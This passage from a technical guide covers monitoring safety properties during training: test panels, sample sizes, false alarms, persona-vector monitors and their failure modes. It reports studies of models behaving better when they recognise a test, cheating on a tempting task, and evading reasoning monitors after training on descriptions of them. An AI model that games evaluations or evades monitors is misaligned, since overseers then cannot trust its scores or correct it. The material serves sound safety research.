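2. Run the panel twice on the starting model to see how much the scores vary by chance.
3. Decide how far each score may fall and what will happen if it falls further.
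4. Run the panel at set intervals during training, saving a checkpoint each time.
5. Compare each result with the starting model, and repeat any alarming test on new prompts before acting on it.

The first three steps come before training because a limit is easy to relax once the other results look good. OpenAI had no deployment test or limit for sycophancy when it released the April 2025 GPT-4o update.

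### Choosing the tests

The table gives a main measure for each property and a second one needed to interpret it.

| Property | Main measure | Report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Expected calibration error on the same questions at every checkpoint | AUROC and accuracy |
| Abstention | Share of unanswerable questions declined | Share of answerable questions declined |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on questions that invite misconceptions | Accuracy on ordinary factual questions |
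| Sycophancy | Errors when the user states a false belief, minus errors when the user states none | How often the model accepts a valid correction |
| Refusal | Share of harmful requests answered | Share of harmless requests declined, and coherence of the answers |
| Rule-following | Share of tasks in which the model breaks a rule | Share of tasks finished |
| Honest reporting | Share of final reports that contradict the record of the work | Share of tasks finished |

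The subtraction used to measure sycophancy removes any general loss of accuracy. That general loss accounted for most of the extra errors in the Oxford warmth experiment. The sycophancy test should also run with and without a user profile.

Measured calibration error can rise even when the model hasn't changed. The measure counts gaps between confidence and accuracy in both directions, so chance differences don't cancel out. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers, each with about a 70 per cent chance of being right, and the tester sorts them into ten groups of ten. The measured error will average about 0.11, even though the true error is zero. With 1,000 answers in ten groups, it will average about 0.04. Testers should therefore keep the number of questions and groups the same throughout a training run.

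Rewards seldom cover the last two rows of the table, which are most relevant to models that act as agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on an October update, includes tests that do. They check whether the models obey restrictions, respect warnings and avoid deceiving users, and one uses a broken search tool. The report also covers harmful requests, jailbreaks and hallucination.

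Past failures are a good source of new tests. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused its internal deployment and turned the observed failures into evaluations. Improving the model's results on those evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use. Tests derived from incidents cover only known kinds of failure, so a panel also needs broad tests that aren't based on past incidents.

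### When to test, and what to compare

Early checkpoints deserve the closest attention. In most of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs on bad medical advice, the last step at which the model was still aligned came within the first four, so a developer who tested every 50 steps would have found only that alignment was already gone. Hallucination is worth testing for at these early checkpoints too, because it sometimes increases before malicious behaviour appears.

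Running twenty tests of 1,500 prompts each at 12 checkpoints requires 360,000 answers. A plan that needs fewer is to save checkpoints often but run the full panel less often, then search backwards after an alarm. Repeatedly halving a range of 64 saved checkpoints finds the point of change in six rounds. This works only if the property stays eroded once it falls. Honesty can dip and recover, and the search could miss such a dip.

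The choice of baseline also matters when training has several stages. If each of five stages raises the rate of unsafe answers by 1 percentage point, the total rise is 5 points, but comparing each stage only with its own starting point may show nothing alarming. Each checkpoint therefore needs to be compared with both the start of the current stage and a fixed reference, such as the first checkpoint that reliably refused harmful requests.

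### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose 3 per cent of a model's answers to harmful requests are unsafe, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 5 per cent. If the test is to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise (its *power*) and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, the number of prompts for each checkpoint is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)²

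where *p* and *q* are the rates before and after. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent false-alarm rate and the 80 per cent power. With *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.05, *n* is about 1,500.

| Rate before | Rate after | Prompts per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 1,500 |
| 3% | 10% | 190 |
| 12% | 32% | 60 |
| 30% | 32% | 8,400 |

The third row matches the rise in abandoned correct answers that Blank and colleagues found in OLMo 3 after DPO. Even a tiny test would have caught that rise. Small changes in refusal are much harder to detect. Latif and colleagues measured a rise from 3.0 to 5.3 per cent using 436 SORRY-Bench prompts. If that were the true change, an ordinary comparison of the two rates would reach statistical significance only about 40 per cent of the time.

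Giving both checkpoints the same prompts makes a change easier to detect, because the analysis can ignore prompts on which they behave alike. If responses to 3 per cent of prompts change from safe to unsafe and 1 per cent change the other way, the unsafe rate rises by 2 points, and about 780 prompts are enough to detect the rise.

Sampling many answers to a few prompts gives less information than sampling the same number of answers to separate prompts, because a model that fails once on a prompt is likely to fail on it again. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, 1,500 answers drawn from 150 prompts, ten per prompt, carry about as much information as 400 answers to separate prompts.

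A perfect score also leaves some doubt. A model with a true unsafe rate of 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of giving no unsafe answers to 300 prompts. To detect rare but serious failures, a developer needs either a far larger test or prompts designed to provoke them.

### Controlling false alarms

A panel with many tests will often raise a false alarm by chance. If nothing has changed and 20 independent tests each have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Over ten checkpoints, the panel would produce ten false alarms on average. They would tend to cluster, because every checkpoint is compared with the same starting scores, and a starting score that is high by chance makes all the later ones look worse.

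The standard correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests, each has a 0.25 per cent chance of a false alarm. This brings the total false-alarm rate back to about 5 per cent, but each test then needs about 2,900 prompts, up from 1,500, to detect a rise from 3 to 5 per cent.

Repeating only the tests that raise an alarm usually takes fewer prompts. If both models answer a new set of prompts and the alarm counts only when the result is significant again, the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the panel is also about 5 per cent. But a real rise must then produce a significant result twice, so with 1,500 prompts each time, the chance of detecting it falls from 80 to 64 per cent. Using 3,000 prompts for the repeat raises that chance to 78 per cent.

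### Deciding when to stop

A developer can decide in advance the largest decline it would accept, and continue training only if the data rule out anything worse. This is a better condition than "no significant change", which a small test will nearly always satisfy.

Suppose the starting rate of unsafe answers is 3 per cent and the limit is a rise of 2 percentage points. The table shows what three results would mean, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for each rise.

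| Prompts | Measured rise | Interval | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0 points | −1.2 to 1.2 | Continue |
| 436 | 0 points | −2.3 to 2.3 | Test more prompts |
| 1,500 | 2 points | 0.6 to 3.4 | Pause and repeat the test |

If the repeat confirms the loss, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, restore the missing goal to the training mix or lower the learning rate. Returning to a checkpoint may lose much of what the run was meant to achieve, as in Schreiber and Goldstein's medical runs.

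The limits can differ between properties. A developer might stop training at once if the model gives more help with weapons, but allow honesty a fixed number of steps to recover, since it can dip temporarily even under a sound reward. The developer has to set that number before training starts, because otherwise any drop could be dismissed as temporary.

### Signals from the rewards and gradients

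Some warning signs come from numbers that training already produces. In GRPO with several rewards, a developer can calculate the correlation between each reward and the advantage in every batch. A negative correlation means that training is reinforcing answers that do worse on that goal.

In the earlier example of four answers to a risky question, the advantage has a correlation of 0.99 with helpfulness and −0.73 with safety. This warning is available before the model's behaviour changes, because the correlations are calculated from the advantages used in the next update.

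If the reward is uncorrelated with the safety score, the correlation measured in a batch of 500 answers will usually fall between about −0.09 and 0.09, so the developer should look for a value below that range or one that stays negative across batches. The correlation is undefined if every answer in a batch has the same safety score. The developer should also record the share of groups with identical scores, which shows how often a goal has no influence.

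Even if no reward measures a property, the developer can calculate a gradient for it from a small set of examples of the desired behaviour, such as good refusals. At intervals, the training program calculates the gradient of the loss on those examples and its cosine similarity to the training gradient.

The inner product is more informative than the cosine because it also helps estimate how much the next step will change the loss on the examples. Most optimizers rescale gradients and average them over recent steps, so the estimate is more accurate if it uses the optimizer's actual change to the parameters.

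No one has established how often these signals give false alarms or miss a loss of honesty or refusal. Gradient measurements can also look reassuring when a property is about to erode, as Guo and colleagues found with their least conflicting examples.

### Movement along trait directions

Monitoring can also use the model's activations. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* in 2025. To find one for dishonesty, a researcher prompts the model to be dishonest and then to be honest, averages the activations in each case, and subtracts the honest average from the dishonest one. The researcher can then compare later checkpoints by how far their activations lie along the resulting direction.

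In an invented example where each activation has two numbers, the average activation is (4, −1) for dishonest answers and (1, 3) for honest ones. The difference is (3, −4), and scaling it to length 1 gives the direction (0.6, −0.8). Before training, the model's average activation on neutral prompts is (2, 2), so its position along this direction is 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4. Training moves that average to (3, 1), which has a position of 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0, so the model has moved 1.4 units towards dishonesty.

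Such a measurement needs a direction that keeps its meaning while the model changes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) found encouraging evidence of this in OLMo 3 7B. Persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. These early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors at the end of pretraining, but adding them to the activations of the finished Instruct model still made the model more malicious or sycophantic.

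However, the strength of that effect does not track the model's ordinary behaviour. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that adding the sycophancy vector had less effect after DPO, yet Blank and colleagues found that the same model family gave up far more correct answers at that stage. This may be because the effect is a change from the model's normal behaviour, and a model that is already sycophantic has less room to become more so.

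Nghiem and colleagues built the most thoroughly tested monitor of this kind. Before fine-tuning, they extracted a direction for each of their seven traits. Every ten steps during fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction. They used a statistical model, fitted to 48 earlier training runs, to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven shifts. The monitor raised an alarm if the predicted rate exceeded 6 per cent.

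They tested it on 468 checkpoints from 36 runs on three datasets that they had not used for fitting. Of these, 217 were dangerous, meaning that more than 6 per cent of each one's answers were misaligned.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector for malice | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total movement of the activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
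| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of traits mattered. A monitor using seven random directions missed 43.9 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints, and one using seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9 per cent. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The harmless answers moved the Llama model's activations 72 per cent as far as the dangerous ones did, yet across all four models the monitor flagged only 0.9 per cent of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2 per cent of dangerous ones.

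The monitor gave almost no advance warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the 6 per cent line in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 steps and the median was zero. The monitor is still useful because it takes much less work than generating and judging answers, so a developer can run it at every checkpoint and save the full panel for the ones it flags.

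False alarms would also be a larger share of all alarms in ordinary training, where dangerous checkpoints should be rare. Nearly half of the test checkpoints were dangerous. If only 1 per cent were, and the error rates stayed the same, about two-thirds of the seven-trait monitor's alarms would be false, compared with 96 per cent for the single persona vector. The seven-trait monitor's true share might be lower, since all five of its false alarms in the main test came from runs that later became dangerous.

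### Where trait monitors fail

The monitor depends heavily on the runs used to fit it. When Nghiem and colleagues left out the harmful-advice data, it missed 7.6 per cent of dangerous checkpoints. When they also left out the extreme-sports data, it missed 68.0 per cent. A developer with only harmless runs could not fit the monitor at all, and would have to produce some harmful runs on purpose.

The monitor also works less well when the model or training method changes. The main tests used LoRA. On runs that updated every parameter, the same monitor missed about 22 per cent of dangerous checkpoints. On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, it missed all of them before it was refitted to that model and 16.4 per cent afterwards. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and refitting did not make it reliable.

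Even within one model, a misalignment direction found after one kind of training may be wrong for another. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) trained one copy of an OLMo 3.1 model on insecure code and another on bad medical advice, then found a misalignment direction in each. Removing the medical copy's own direction from its activations made it less misaligned, but removing the code copy's direction from them made it significantly more misaligned. A monitor built on the code direction might therefore mismeasure the effects of training on bad medical advice.

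All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, mostly on deliberately bad data. It is an open question whether monitoring trait directions would reveal a slow loss of calibration or abstention during reinforcement learning on several goals. Nghiem and colleagues also leave reinforcement learning to future work.

### Predicting the damage before training

Predicting erosion would be more useful than detecting it once it has begun. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports an attempt to predict how harmless a model's answer to each question would be after fine-tuning, using only the activations the question produced before fine-tuning. The researchers measured these activations along 150 random directions. They then fitted a linear model to predict the harmlessness scores for some questions and tested it on others.

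The predictions explained 22 to 52 per cent of the variation in scores. According to the study's slides, their typical error was 3 to 7.5 points lower than the error from guessing the average score every time. The original model's activations therefore contain some information about which questions are vulnerable.

Fitting the predictor requires scores from a model that has already been through the training, so it can't yet forecast whether a run will go wrong. It could help a developer design a panel, however. After one trial run, the developer could use it to pick other questions on which the same training is likely to do the most damage, and small losses would show up sooner on those.

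### Models that recognize tests

The monitoring described so far relies on a model behaving the same way in tests as it does in use. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the rate of misalignment on the company's existing tests unexpectedly fell to zero. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic checked this result by altering the model's activations to suppress its awareness of being tested.

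OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) directly compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. The decisions arose when an agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests, so test recognition can cause false alarms as well as false reassurance.

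The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seemed to matter most. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

An informal experiment in November 2026 found a large effect in one recent model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

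| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The sentence mentions behaviour as well as testing, so the result is compatible with OpenAI's finding that the stated purpose matters more than the fact of a test. The result comes from a single task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

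The figures also show how recognition can distort a comparison between two versions of a model. Cheating fell by 46 points from one version to the next with the sentence, but by only 23 points without it. Similarly, if a model gets better at recognizing tests during training, its scores may improve between checkpoints while its behaviour in use stays the same or gets worse.

A panel can partly guard against this by including each test in two forms, with and without clues that it is a test, and tracking the difference in results. It can also use real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes taking conversations from a recent deployment, removing identifying details and letting the new model continue them from the same starting point. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies this kind of simulation to the company's internal coding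 work and also covers the model's reasoning about tests and graders during training.

Outside researchers usually cannot do the same. As OpenAI acknowledges, real conversations are private, so the most informative evidence is often available only to the company that built the model.

### Training to the test

A panel also loses its value if developers train on material that resembles it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models on cases like those in a test of fictional ethical dilemmas. Scores on that test improved, but results on separate audits did not. Training a model instead to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, though this material resembled the test much less.

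Just describing a test in the training data can have a similar effect. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* summarizes research in which models trained on descriptions of evaluation design scored as safer on benchmarks, and models trained on descriptions of systems that monitor written reasoning evaded those systems. It would help to hide part of the panel from the people who choose the training data, and to filter descriptions of that part out of the data. If scores rise on the tests the team can see but not on the hidden ones, the improvement is probably narrow.

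Testing behaviour on any fixed set of prompts can also miss erosion. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) showed this with models built for the purpose, which kept the same refusal rate and the same scores on a probe of their activations while becoming much easier to push into harmful compliance.

### How far to rely on internal monitors

Monitors that read activations are becoming more important because written reasoning is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

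Anthropic already uses internal monitors in production, based on tools that translate a model's activations into text. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, one of these tools detected awareness of being tested that did not appear in the model's output. But Lindsey writes that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. His team has also moved away from trying to explain a model's mechanisms completely, which has proved difficult.

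The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that many monitoring techniques are new, their limits are poorly understood, and some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops. An internal monitor used during training therefore needs checks of its own. If the developer runs the behavioural panel only when the monitor raises an alarm, the developer won't find out what the monitor misses. Running the panel on a random sample of the checkpoints that the monitor has passed would give an estimate of how often it misses a problem, and would show when it needs refitting.
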